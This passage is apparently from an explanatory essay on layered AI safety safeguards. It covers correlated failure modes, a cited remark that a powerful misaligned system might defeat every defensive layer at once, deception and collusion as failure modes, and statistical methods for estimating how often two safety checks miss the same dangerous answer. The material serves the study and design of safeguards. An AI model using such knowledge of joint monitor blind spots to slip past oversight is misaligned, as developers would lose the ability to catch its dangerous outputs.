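Dung and Mai's table can't supply such a probability, however. A failure mode makes failure possible, not certain, so two techniques can share one and still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai also call their analysis exploratory and their list incomplete, and some entries are debatable. In the table, they treat *iterated amplification*, in which a human splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

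The case for layers doesn't require full independence. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that all current techniques are flawed but that layering them can still give much stronger protection. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) acknowledges that a powerful misaligned system might defeat every layer at once, which would make the correlation between failures 1. It expects a lower correlation in practice because the system would not know exactly which defences it faced. That is a reason to doubt perfect correlation, but it doesn't show how far below 1 the correlation is.

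Adding layers can also leave fewer resources for each one. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, asks whether several layers are always better than one strong layer. Suppose a developer has the resources for either one check that misses 0.5% of dangerous answers or two that each miss 2%. The pair is better only if both checks miss the same dangerous answer less than 0.5% of the time, so the second must catch more than three quarters of what the first misses.

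### Counting joint misses

To tighten the upper bound, a developer has to run the checks on the same cases and count how often they miss together. Testing even one pair together helps, because ten checks can't all miss more often than any two of them both miss.

Suppose each of two checks misses 1% of dangerous answers, and a developer tests both on 10,000 answers known to be dangerous. If no answer gets past both, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.03%. From the separate rates alone, the developer could conclude only that it is at most 1%. The developer can save some work by giving the second check only the roughly 100 answers that the first one missed. But even independent checks would both miss the same answer about once in 10,000 on average, and one joint miss raises the 95% upper limit to about 0.05%.

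The cases are hard to collect. If the model writes a dangerous answer on 0.1% of prompts, collecting 10,000 such answers takes about 10 million prompts. Joint misses also go unnoticed in normal use unless someone independently knows that the answer was dangerous. Better safeguards make the problem worse. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that the correlation between two checks can't be estimated if one of them almost never misses. Chen's 17 joint failures came from a test that was hard for all the models, and they still leave a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

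Testing on deliberately difficult cases produces more misses, but it can make versions look independent when they are not. In the earlier example with θ = 0.1 on a tenth of the inputs, a developer who tests only on that tenth will see each version fail on 10% of the cases and two fail together on 1%, as independent versions would. If the developer assumes the versions are also independent in normal use and squares the overall failure rate of 1%, the resulting estimate of 0.01% is ten times too low. The correct joint failure rate is 0.1%, which is the 1% measured on hard inputs multiplied by the share of hard inputs in normal use.
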